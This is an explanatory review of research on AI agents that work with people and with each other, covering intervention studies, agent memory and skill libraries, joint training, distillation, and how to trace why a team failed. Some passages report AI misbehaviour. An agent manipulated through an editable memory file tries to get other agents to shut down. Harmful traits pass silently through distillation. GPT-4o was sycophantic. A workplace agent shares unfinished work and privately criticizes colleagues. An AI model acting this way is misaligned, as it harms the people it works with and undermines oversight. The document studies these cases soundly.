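Collaborative Gym leaves the partners to decide who does what. *Cocoa* (Feng, August and colleagues, 2024) shows the division of work in the document. The agent proposes a plan as a list of steps, and the researcher can edit the steps and assign each one to the agent or to themselves. The researcher can also run the plan one step at a time, correct a result, and change the later steps accordingly.

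Sixteen researchers used both Cocoa and an ordinary chat interface for about 25 minutes each. They found Cocoa easier to steer, giving it a median rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for chat. Ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly between the two. With Cocoa, they spent 34% of the session just reading the agent's output, compared with 54% with chat.

In the lab, participants handed almost everything to the agent, partly because they were curious and short of time. Seven of them then used Cocoa on their own projects for a week and kept more steps for themselves, such as strategic decisions, close reading and the core idea of a project. One kept the last step of a plan because nobody had done that part before. Their goals also changed as results came in, which the assistance game doesn't allow for. The seven had volunteered to continue, so they may have liked Cocoa more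 than most people would.

### When people step in

Builders can also learn from the moments when people take control without being asked. To study this, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, collected a dataset called CowCorpus. Twenty people each did 20 tasks with an agent that operates a web browser, such as finding a flight or a used car. Ten of the tasks were the same for everyone, and each person chose the other ten. Users could pause the agent, take over and hand control back. On the shared tasks, the agent averaged 7.1 steps and the person 1.6.

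People stepped in mainly when the agent made a mistake or got stuck in a loop, when it ignored or misjudged a preference, or when the website had something it couldn't handle, such as a captcha. Some preferences came out only during the task. For example, people who asked for toothpaste often named a brand only after seeing the agent choose the wrong one.

Guo and colleagues sorted the users into four groups by style. Hands-off users rarely intervened. Takeover users stepped in late and usually finished the job themselves. Hands-on users stepped in often and regularly swapped control with the agent. Collaborative users made short, early corrections and nearly always handed control back. The researchers chose the number of groups, and 20 people are too few to show how common each style is.

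It was hard to predict when users would intervene. The best model the researchers trained on the data was right on 85.3% of steps, the same as a program that always predicted no intervention, because users intervened on only about one step in seven. The trained model did predict some interventions correctly. Its F1 score, a standard measure that combines hits and false alarms (1 is perfect), was 0.30, compared with 0.26 for a program that predicted an intervention at every step.

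The researchers then built an agent that asked for input only when the trained model expected the user to step in. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than users had rated the earlier version. Twelve of them had never used the earlier version, and the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two versions, so the higher ratings are weak evidence that the predictions helped.

### Noticing what nobody asked for

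An agent that overlooks a problem won't consider whether to ask about it. Some tasks in Wu and colleagues' benchmark tested this with needs that nobody was responsible for meeting. The leading models met the need in 73% of tests. Across all 19 models, only 12% of failed runs contained any sign that the model had recognized the problem, although a model may notice something without mentioning it.

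In one task, the agent was a buyer at a university, and a supplier emailed that prices would rise 9% on Monday. GPT-6 Astra checked the team's queue and found that a colleague on leave had an approved order for £18,640 planned for Monday. It placed the order early and saved £1,677. Claude Opus 5.5 read the email four times but protected only its own orders from the increase. In a task about a surgery schedule, however, Opus checked a colleague's list and had a patient with a latex allergy moved to the first slot, as the rules required, while Astra never opened the list.

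When the agent placed a colleague's order, a person had already approved it, and the agent changed only the date. It is safer for an agent to act in such cases than in those that need a new decision.

Agents also took the initiative less often when they were busy. Three leading models did so in 92% of runs on a quiet simulated workday and 72% on a busy one. Increasing the reasoning effort of six models raised their initiative by an average of 8.4 points, though one of them got much worse because it read less of the shared workspace.

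### A chatbot in a group discussion

In a group, a chatbot's contributions also affect how people treat each other. *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, July 2026) studied 33 groups of students who had to decide by text chat whether to send rescuers after a stranded climber. Sixteen groups had two students and a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was told to act like a peer. The other 17 had three students. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes the study in detail.

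The chatbot contributed the most in all 16 of its groups, but its messages contained less new information and less meaning per turn than the students' messages. The students in those groups also responded less to what others said, scoring 0.065 on a measure of responsiveness compared with 0.098 in the all-student groups. They felt that influence was less equally shared and reported a weaker sense of belonging, though the difference in belonging was borderline. The effect was there from the start of the discussion and didn't grow.

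Group size could explain part of it, since students with a chatbot had only one other person to respond to, while the rest had two. Including pairs of students without a chatbot would have helped separate the effect of group size from that of the chatbot. The chatbot was also a small, older model, and a better one might have added more. Students felt less valued when the chatbot took up more of the conversation (a correlation of −0.52), but with 16 groups the true correlation could be anywhere from close to zero to about −0.8.

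*Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025), an earlier study of students solving problems together, found no such crowding out. Students sent a median of 10 messages in groups without a chatbot, 12 with a supportive one and 11 with a contrarian one, and took part about equally in all three. Both studies could be right, because these results cover how much students wrote, not whether they responded to each other.

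How a chatbot sounds can matter as well as how much it talks. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024), people who worked with an unhelpful AI that sounded human rarely said "we", which the researchers took as a sign of low cohesion. Groups with an unhelpful AI that sounded robotic were the most cohesive, perhaps because it was easier to treat the AI as an outsider. Counting pronouns is a rough measure of cohesion, but the result is a reason not to make an unreliable chatbot sound human.

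### An agent in company teams

The groups in these studies were temporary, but Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied Team Agent, which joined more than 20 existing teams at a large technology company for five months. Without being asked, it could read a team's chats and documents, file bug reports, schedule meetings and message people privately. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams.

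Some found it very useful. It recovered a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, and a manager then approved the document. It also found a software fault in a way that one participant thought no person would have tried.

Many of its failures happened because it didn't know a team's unwritten rules. It treated old drafts as current and filled documents with comments about contradictions between versions, which took up part of the developers' morning. It tagged a vice president in 16 bug reports. When someone said that a poster was coming along well, it posted a link to the unfinished poster. It also offered to set up meetings for people who were enjoying a debate.

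When Team Agent reacted to a request for help in a chat, colleagues assumed someone was handling the request and didn't reply, even if the agent wasn't helping. After the agent privately criticized people's tone, some spoke less freely or moved to chats without it.

Several participants compared Team Agent to a new employee, who would normally start with easy tasks and earn more freedom by doing them well. Team Agent had wide freedom from the first day. "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space," one said. Judging when it had earned more freedom was difficult, because it could be excellent at debugging but poor at social norms, a combination people don't expect in a colleague.

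The researchers deliberately chose people with positive and negative views, so the interviews show what can go wrong but not how often. Eleven of the 17 were software engineers, and four had used the agent for only a week. The study relied on what people remembered. The agent's developers co-wrote it, but other researchers did the interviews and analysis.

Some of these problems may persist with better models. In one set of tests by Wu and colleagues, a colleague who held a key fact became upset and withdrew. The leading models passed only 45% of these tests, and often failed because they missed why the colleague had gone quiet.

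### Rules for taking the initiative

The rules about asking and sharing control are based mostly on calculations and experiments, while those about groups are based more on small studies and interviews.

- Set the threshold for asking by the type of action. Before a payment that nobody can reverse, the chatbot should ask even if it is nearly sure. For a draft, it should usually make one and invite corrections, since people often don't know what they want until they see something.
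- Ask a question that decides between specific options, and say what will happen by default if nobody answers. The default should be something the person can undo.
- After each answer, restate the whole request in one piece and work from that version. The person can then spot a misunderstanding, and the model doesn't have to piece the request together from the conversation.
- Look for unmet needs on a schedule, especially on busy days. This can be as simple as an instruction to read the team's queue and absent colleagues' lists before finishing.
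- Act unasked when a person has already made the decision or when the action is easy to undo. Otherwise, tell the person responsible.
- Hand over when the obstacle is ability, such as a captcha, and report what is done and what remains. Afterward, the agent should offer to continue, but some people will prefer to finish the job themselves.
- In a group chat, speak when someone asks or when there is a new fact to add. The agent should react to a request for help only if it is taking on the job, and should then say so and report the result.
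- Get permission before sharing someone's unfinished work, even if the agent can open the file.
- Expand the agent's freedom one type of task at a time, based on its record with that task. Success at fixing bugs is no reason to let it comment on how colleagues talk to each other.

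## Learning from each other

An agent that has worked with a team for a month is no better at the job than on its first day unless something has changed in the text it reads or in the model itself. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and ordinary use leaves them alone. So whatever an agent learns from a partner has to come back as text in its context window or go into a later round of training. There are four main routes:

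| Route | What changes | Which way learning runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agents store lessons or skills for others to reuse | Text or code that enters the context window later | Both ways if every agent can read and write, otherwise one way |
| Agents train together on a shared reward | The weights of all the agents in training | Both ways, but only until training ends |
| A model trains on another model's output | The weights of the model that trains | One way, unless two models train on each other |
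| People and chatbots teach each other | The person's skill, and the chatbot's notes or the weights of a later model | Both ways, but usually through separate processes |

### One agent teaches another

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) let 20 researchers probe a group of agents for two weeks. The agents had their own virtual machines, email accounts and chat channels. They ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that keeps an agent's instructions and memory in files the agent can rewrite.

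One agent, Doug, had worked out how to download research papers, with some help from people. The researchers prompted Doug to teach this to Mira, an agent on a different machine. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The lesson went like this:

1. Doug sent the download command that had worked on its own machine.
2. Mira tried it and got a file of only 1.9 kilobytes. The website had sent a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block bots, instead of the paper. Mira also found that its machine had no browser.
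3. Mira reported both problems and asked how Doug dealt with the website.
4. Doug suggested asking a person for the file, trying another address for the same archive, or solving the CAPTCHA in a browser. It also posted its own browser setup.
5. Mira tried the other address, and it worked.

The first attempt failed because Doug had assumed that Mira's machine was like its own. Mira's precise report of the failure saved the lesson by letting Doug move from a command to rules of thumb and then to the details of its setup. This is one case, and the researchers prompted it. It also doesn't show whether Mira could repeat the download a week later, which would depend on what it wrote in its memory files.

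The same files can spread bad lessons. A researcher persuaded Ash, an agent he didn't own, to write a "constitution" with him and keep a link to it in its memory. He could still edit the document, and he added holidays on which Ash had to behave in certain ways. On one of them, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked. An agent that learns from a file therefore needs to know who can edit that file.

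### A skill library that two agents share

Doug and Mira exchanged advice in conversation. *CoWork-X* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead had two agents learn from a shared library of skills. They make burgers in a game based on Overcooked, without exchanging messages. The team earns 20 points for each order it delivers and 5 for each intermediate step, such as cooking the beef, and loses 10 for each failed order.

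The library is a file of program code that contains the conditions for each action and the steps for each dish. Both agents follow it during play without calling a language model. After each game, Gemini 3 Pro reads a log of the errors, the agents' idle periods and the time spent on each kind of action, then rewrites the file for the next game. It also receives the best earlier version, so it can undo a change that made things worse.

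Agents' lessons about teamwork can end up in code. In one case, the original rule let an agent start a burger if at least one piece of bread was left, so both agents would go for the last piece and one would get stuck. The new rule required at least two pieces, in case the partner took one, and the score rose from 160 to 180.

The researchers deliberately started with a broken library, and the first four games scored between −60 and −40. The average score rose from 52 over the first ten games to 109 over the next ten and 128 over the last ten. The best of three other methods averaged 6 over all 30 games, but these methods started afresh each game. The comparison shows that carrying something over between games helps, but it doesn't show that a code library is the best thing to carry over.

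The improvement was also unsteady. Seven of the last ten games scored 180, but two scored −50. Results depended on which model did the rewriting, too. In separate tests with five attempts per model, Gemini models and GLM-4.7 reached a stable score above 120 four times, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 did so twice, and Qwen3-235B stayed around −60.

A separate program learns from what both agents did, and both then get the result, so strictly speaking neither agent learns from the other. The learning happens outside the game because there's no time for it during play. A game took 2.6 seconds to play, compared with 71 seconds for the best of the other methods. Including the rewriting, each game took about 160 seconds but used about a quarter fewer tokens.

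### How much experience carries over

Outside a game with fixed rules, agents often fail to use what they have learned. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures this with six series of related tasks, in which early tasks contain clues for later ones. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. An agent that remembers this needs fewer searches for later questions. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

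They ran each system with its memory and again with a fresh start on every task, then calculated

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (best possible score − score without).

If a system scores 0.40 from a fresh start and 0.55 with memory, and the best possible score is 1, its gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average gain of almost exactly 25% over the six series. It used no special memory, just the full history of its earlier tasks in its context window.

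The researchers compared full history with three kinds of memory. With a notepad, the agent keeps its own notes and rereads them at each step. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE keeps a playbook that it updates after each task. These are the gains for the three models that the researchers tested with more than one method:

| Model | Full history | Notepad | Mem0 | ACE |
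|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | 20.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | not tested | not tested |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems. Their evidence is weaker than this suggests, because Mem0 tied with full history on GPT-5.4, the notepad did better on Gemini, and the uncertainty for most systems is several points either way. ACE was clearly poor value, at about $63 per run compared with $18 for full history on the same model. Keeping the full history is possible only while it fits in the context window, which it mostly did here because each series had only tens of tasks.

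The agents had two typical problems: they held on to early conclusions after feedback showed that these were wrong, and they mistook coincidences for rules. In a series about disease outbreaks, none of the systems learned much, apparently because correlations in the data misled them.

These gains are all above zero, so some memory was better than none. *SCLATE* (2026) also found that every memory setup beat having no memory, for ten models over 346 rounds of tasks. However, adding a separate memory system to an agent's built-in memory lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

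Memory can still become harmful as it grows. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which a model kept condensing its experience into a running text. This helped at first, but the model eventually performed worse than an agent with no memory. One possible reason is that lessons from one kind of task can interfere with another. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), coding agents saved only skills that had passed a test. An agent that looked up skills by type of task scored, on average, 0.063 higher than one that used a single memory for everything and 0.055 higher than one that never updated its memory, so the single memory was no better than one that was never updated.

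Access to other agents' skills doesn't guarantee an improvement either. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), groups of five agents wrote and revised their own skill files, and agents in some groups could also copy each other's. Given the same computation for learning, neither of the two models tested was clearly more accurate when its agents could copy. Eichhorn and colleagues report that copying helped one model's agents find useful skills sooner and led the other's to search less on their own. Agents didn't see how their peers scored on the final test questions, so they may have had trouble telling which files were worth copying.

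### Lessons that come from luck

In management research, superstitious learning means drawing a lesson from an outcome that was due to chance. Lattimer and colleagues report that agents do this too. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested how much it matters whether an agent writes the lesson down and reads it later.

Each of 256 made-up situations had a recurring task, two tools for it and a log of how often each tool had worked. The better tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. In the previous run, an agent had chosen the better tool, but the run failed because of a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson from that run, using the instructions from ReasoningBank, a published memory system. A new session of the same model then got the full log, the result of the previous run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

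One failure should hardly affect that choice. If the better tool has worked 270 times out of 300, one more failure lowers its success rate from 90% to 89.7%. But with the lesson in their context windows, the 11 models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% with an irrelevant note instead. They had information about the failure in both cases, so the difference came from the written lesson.

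Some of these choices were defensible, because a recent failure can mean that a tool is currently broken. Half of the logs included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, which rules out that explanation. The lesson's effect was about 18 percentage points without that statement and 4 points with it. Six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Kimi K3, were clearly affected, one by 35 points, while the effect on the three Claude and two GPT models was small. In the reverse case, where the worse tool had succeeded by luck, the estimated effect of the lesson was only 0.2 points, though this doesn't rule out harm.

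Better instructions for writing lessons led the models to choose the worse tool less often. When Nakayashiki added three sentences asking the writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time, the models chose the worse tool 7.5% of the time. When the writer got the same instruction after successes and failures, and could say that nothing needed to change, the figure fell to 3.1%. The original instruction for failures asks for recovery procedures, which may lead the writer to recommend a change even when the decision was fine.

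Each lesson in this experiment reached one reader. In a shared library, a lesson from one lucky or unlucky run could mislead a whole team, so each entry should include its conditions and evidence to help readers judge when it applies and how far to trust it. Doug's lesson could read: "On a cloud machine, the main address may return a CAPTCHA page instead of the paper. Try the archive's other address. This worked once, on one machine."

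### Training agents together

Joint training puts what the agents learn into their weights. In the common-payoff model, the agents choose actions to get the highest total reward for the team. In joint training, the developer looks for the weights that produce such actions:

maximize over θ¹, …, θᴺ: E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(xₜ, aₜ¹, …, aₜᴺ) ].

Here θⁱ stands for the weights of agent *i*, which determine how it chooses its action aₜⁱ, and xₜ is the state of the world at step *t*. R is the team's reward, and γ, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. Agents can also share one set of weights and differ only in their instructions. In CoWork-X, Lin and colleagues also define one reward for the whole team, but they update the skill library and keep the weights fixed.

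Suppose one agent writes code and another writes tests for it. A training loop could work like this:

1. The team attempts a task several times. At some point the coder gets a request and writes four different replies to it.
2. The team continues from each reply, and a program scores the finished code. Say the scores are 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, for an average of 0.5.
3. Each reply gets credit for the difference from the average, which is +0.4, 0, 0 and −0.4.
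4. Training changes the coder's weights to make the first reply more likely and the last one less likely.
5. The tester goes through the same steps, with its own replies compared with each other.
6. The updated agents start on new tasks, so each one now learns to work with a partner that has also changed.

Step 5 needs to be separate because the coder and the tester respond to different requests, so comparing their scores would partly reflect which one had the easier job. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by comparing replies only within the same role and the same turn. On long planning tasks, its jointly trained teams of small models reached 96.0% to 99.5% accuracy, compared with 14.0% to 47.0% for single agents trained by reinforcement learning. The gains were smaller for coding (3.9% to 7.6%) and mathematics (9.0% to 17.9%).

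Also in 2025, Mo, Li and colleagues trained one model to act as both a planner and the workers that carry out its plan (*Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization*). It did 18.4% better on average than single-agent versions on three sets of questions that require searching for information. Eichhorn and colleagues report that s³, a 2026 method that also uses cooperative reinforcement learning, improved how agents explore and pool information.

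Teams can also improve through practice alone, as the self-organizing teams described earlier did when they learned discussion strategies from a few practice problems.

Agents learn from each other during joint training because each agent's reward depends on what its partners do. But their weights are fixed when training ends, so they don't keep adapting to new partners. They may also have settled on conventions that only they share.

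### Learning from another model's output

In distillation, one model, the student, trains on what another model, the teacher, produces. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean popularized the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). The teacher can provide more than its answer. For the next word after "The capital of Australia is", it might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.90, "Sydney" 0.09 and "Melbourne" 0.01. The student's training then reduces

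−Σ p(word) × log q(word),

where *p* is the teacher's probability for each word and *q* is the student's. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. The student therefore learns the right answer and also that Sydney is a more tempting mistake than Melbourne.

Developers often train a student chatbot using only the text a teacher chatbot produces. The teacher answers many questions, a filter removes the bad answers, and the student learns to produce the rest. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models this way on about 800,000 examples from its R1 model. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a hard high-school mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek trained the same base model by trial and error instead.

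The teacher learns nothing from distillation. An exception is *Deep Mutual Learning* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2018), in which two image-recognition networks trained at the same time, each partly on the other's predictions, and both improved. Distillation may also fail to pass on the ability to cooperate, as the maze tests of small distilled models by Davidson and colleagues suggest.

A student model can also learn something nobody meant to teach. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and then had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and trained another copy of the original model on what was left. Asked for its favorite animal, this copy answered "owl" more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

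Harmful traits spread the same way. Another teacher had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. The researchers filtered its numbers too, removing ones with bad associations, such as 666. Its student still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

The trait generally didn't pass between different base models, which suggests that the numbers contained no hidden message that any reader could pick up. A simplified version of the researchers' mathematical argument shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and the student start with the same weights, and the teacher's acquires its trait through a small change *d* to those weights. On any input, this changes the teacher's output by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to each weight. Now the student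 takes a small training step to bring its output closer to the teacher's. Its weights change by c*J*ᵀ*Jd*, where *c* is a small positive number. Comparing the two changes gives

d · (c*J*ᵀ*Jd*) = c|*Jd*|² ≥ 0.

The student's change therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input. Imitating lists of numbers moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, and so toward the teacher's preference for owls. A student with a different starting point has a different *J*, so the argument doesn't apply. The proof covers one small step, while real training takes many, so the experiments are the main evidence.

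When the researchers put the number examples in a model's context window instead of training on them, the model didn't pick up the teacher's preference. Agents that read each other's notes are therefore less exposed to this kind of transfer than models that train on each other's output. If the teacher and student share a base model, the developer has to know how the teacher behaves as well as filter the training data.

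### What people keep when the chatbot is gone

A chatbot can improve someone's work without teaching them anything, so researchers have to test the person without the chatbot to see whether they learned. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, students reviewed a topic with their teacher, solved practice problems and then took an exam without any aids.

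The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three conditions for the practice problems. One group used only their books and notes. Another had an ordinary chat interface with GPT-4. The third had a tutor version of GPT-4 that was given the solution to each problem, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of the answer.

| Practice with | Practice score, compared with books only | Exam score, compared with books only |
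|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | About the same |

Many students using the ordinary chatbot just asked for the answer, and the chatbot was wrong about half the time. They didn't think they had learned less. The tutor version avoided the harm. Its users did far better in practice but no better in the exam, although they thought they had.

Newer models make fewer mistakes in high-school mathematics, but that doesn't solve the problem of students copying their answers. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar effect in programmers. Fifty-two programmers learned an unfamiliar code library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterward, without the assistant, those who had used it averaged 50% and the others 67%. The group with the assistant hadn't finished their tasks significantly faster either.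 Within that group, people who asked the assistant to explain concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it do the work scored below 40%. These subgroups were small, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so more motivated people may have asked more questions.

Chatbots can teach well when the lesson is built around them. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025), 194 physics students at Harvard took one lesson at home with an AI tutor and another in class, where they worked on problems with their instructors' help. The instructors had written step-by-step solutions for the tutor and told it to reveal one step at a time. Students' median learning gain was more than twice as high with the tutor, and most spent less time on the lesson. But they took the test right after the lesson, so the trial didn't measure how long the knowledge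 lasted.

These trials teach things that many people already know. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach people something new in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2025). They used AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It isn't a chatbot and can't explain its moves, so the researchers had to extract its ideas:

1. They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal calculations that separated positions where it chose one plan from positions where it chose another.
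2. They kept patterns that were rare in human games and that another, weaker network could learn from examples.
3. They picked positions that showed each pattern clearly and turned them into puzzles.
4. Four top grandmasters tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas.

All four grandmasters did better on the second set of puzzles, but there was no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from getting used to the puzzles. AlphaZero did not learn from them in return.

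### What chatbots gain from people's corrections

When a person corrects a chatbot, the correction stays in the context window for the rest of the conversation. If the chatbot has a memory, it can also save the correction as a note, which is a stored lesson like Doug's and can go wrong in the same ways. Neither changes the model, so other users benefit only if they share the memory or the developer uses the correction in training.

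The usual way to train on people's judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described how it works:

1. People write good answers to a set of requests, and the model trains on them.
2. The model writes several answers to each new request, and people rank them.
3. A second model learns to predict these rankings.
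4. The chatbot trains by reinforcement learning to write answers that the second model ranks highly.

People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but no such training. Feedback made the small model much better at doing what people asked, but not more knowledgeable than GPT-3.

A chatbot trained on people's feedback learns what they approve of, which isn't always what is right. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had kept this behavior in check. A correction that includes the reason, or evidence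 a program can check, gives a developer more to train on than a thumbs-down.

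## Finding out why a team failed

A correction helps only if it addresses the cause of the failure, which is hard to find when several agents share a job. The record of one run can be thousands of lines long, and a reader may blame the last agent for a mistake made earlier. A builder can narrow down the causes by rerunning the task, changing one thing each time, and then read the record knowing roughly what to look for.

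### Changing one thing at a time

Start by running the same team again several times without changing anything, because some failures are bad luck. Nearly half of the Opus 5 teams' failed group orders and bookings, for example, succeeded when Paliskara and colleagues repeated them unchanged. A change has to beat that kind of rate before it counts as a fix. Then:

1. Run the single-agent baseline with the same model, tools and total budget. If the agent fails too, better teamwork is unlikely to help. If it succeeds, the team is losing something in the way it divides the work or puts it back together.
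2. Switch off messages but leave shared files alone, so that only one channel changes. A large drop means that the messages carry something the team needs. If the result hardly changes, as with the coding pairs in CooperBench, the agents are sending the wrong things or not acting on them.
3. Replace one partner with a program that always does its part correctly, as Yadav and colleagues did, and then do the same for each of the others. If the team recovers, the problem was probably in the role that the program took over. This works only for roles simple enough to script.
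4. Read the record of a failed run for the first error that mattered.

Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, ran comparisons like the first two. Their benchmark has 100 tasks in an online role-playing game, where teams of 3 to 20 agents with different skills might have to mine ore, smelt it and forge swords. Each agent takes one action per round and can't see what the others are thinking. These are the results with Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the four main models:

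| Setup | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 5.7% |
| Team without messages, following a plan written by people | 17.6% |
| Team without messages | 22.9% |
| One agent with all the roles and items | 28.6% |
| Ordinary team | 52.0% |
| Team with one agent that sees every message and coordinates | 60.0% |

Messages clearly mattered, since teams did less than half as well without them. The single agent's score is harder to interpret. It played about as many rounds as the team but took only one action per round, so it scored lower partly because it had far fewer actions.

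The coordinator's advantage may be luck. Every score except the ordinary team's matches a whole number of tasks out of 34 or 35, which suggests that those runs covered fewer tasks. On a 35-task subset, the ordinary team scored 54.3%, or 19 tasks, and a score of 60% would be 21 tasks, a difference of two.

### Finding the first error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) made a research problem of identifying the responsible agent and the exact step of its error from the record of a failed run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. A method's step accuracy is the probability that it picks this step, and its agent accuracy is the probability that the agent acting at the step it picks is the responsible one. Agent accuracy is the looser measure,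 because an agent may act many times in a run.

An example from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, shows why the choice of step can be difficult:

1. A supervisor agent tells a phone agent to log in to an app and gives an email address as the username.
2. The phone agent looks up the app's instructions, which say that the username is the account's phone number.
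3. It tries the email address anyway, and the app rejects it.
4. It tells the supervisor that the login details are wrong and asks for the right ones, without mentioning the phone number.

The failed logins repeat until the task fails. The supervisor made the first mistake, but the phone agent could have corrected it at step 3 and was the only agent with the information to do so. Someone reading only the end of the record would conclude that the supervisor had the wrong password.

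Readers may still disagree about which step to blame, but they can test their answers by correcting the suspected step, rerunning everything after it several times, and checking whether the team succeeds more often than in reruns without the correction.

*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) targets the step at which the failure becomes unrecoverable. This can come later than the first error, for example when a checker approves a wrong figure that it could have caught. Knowing both steps helps a builder see what to prevent and where a check was missing.

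A model can help read the record of a failed run to find the error. *BLADE* (2026) includes three basic strategies in its comparison: reading the whole record at once, going through it step by step, and binary search. In binary search, the model repeatedly decides which half of the remaining record contains the error, so a record of 1,000 steps takes about ten decisions. If it makes a wrong decision early on, it searches the wrong part of the record from then on.

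Models have become good at finding out why a single agent failed from the record of its run. *CoEvo-RSI* describes performance on that task as nearly saturated and tests on 1,750 team records instead. Each run in its data has one decisive error, but real failures can have several interacting causes, according to *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). If a run still fails after one step is corrected, there may be another error.

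### Fourteen types of failure

To decide what to fix first, a builder has to sort failures from many runs into types. The best-known list of types comes from Cemri and colleagues at Berkeley. Their annotators started without any categories. They read more than 150 records from five team systems, labeled each problem in their own words, and compared and grouped the labels until further records added nothing new. This took each annotator more than 20 hours.

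Three annotators then checked whether the categories were clear enough for different people to use in the same way. They measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two people would agree on half of all labels by chance but actually agree on 94%, kappa is (0.94 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.88. On the first five records, the annotators reached a kappa of only 0.24. They merged, split and rewrote the categories, then scored 0.92 on five new records and 0.84 on another five. The paper's reported kappa of 0.88 is the average of those two scores, so it is based on ten records, not all 150.

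The final list has 14 types of failure in three groups. The shares below are from an early version of the paper, which covered just over 200 records.

| Group | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 42% | Repeating finished steps (17%), not following the task's requirements (11%), not recognizing when to stop (10%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | Acting against one's own reasoning (14%), guessing instead of asking (12%), drifting off the task (7%) |
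| Checking the work | 21% | Stopping too early (8%), missing or incomplete checks (7%), incorrect checks (7%) |

The other five types are neglecting an assigned role, losing the conversation history, restarting the conversation, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input. Together they made up only 8% of failures.

The published dataset has more than 1,600 annotated records, too many for people to read, so Cemri and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the definitions and some examples and had it do the labeling. Its labels agreed with those of the human annotators at a kappa of 0.77, though the test used only five records.

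Changing a team's design may reduce its failures. ChatDev, a system in which agents play roles in a software company, built 25.0% of a set of small programs correctly with GPT-4o. Clearer role descriptions raised this to 34.4%, and an added check of the finished program against the original goal raised it to 40.6%. The check was probably the more useful change, because ChatDev's existing reviewers often looked only at whether the code compiled, and they approved a chess game that accepted illegal moves. Most programs still failed after either change, and the gains are uncertain because the three percentages fit 8, 11 and 13 programs out of only 32.

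### What the list misses

Cemri and colleagues used models from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families, which newer models have replaced. Their list of failure types is still useful, but the shares they reported for each type are out of date. IBM and UC Berkeley applied the list to 310 records of agents diagnosing faults in computer systems. Runs with Gemini 3 Flash contained 2.6 types of failure on average, and runs with GPT-OSS-120B contained 5.3, often because one early mistake led to others. Incorrect checking was the strongest predictor of failure for all three models tested. In their account of the study, Cemri, Pan and Stoica separate fatal types from benign ones, so the most common type isn't always the one to fix first.

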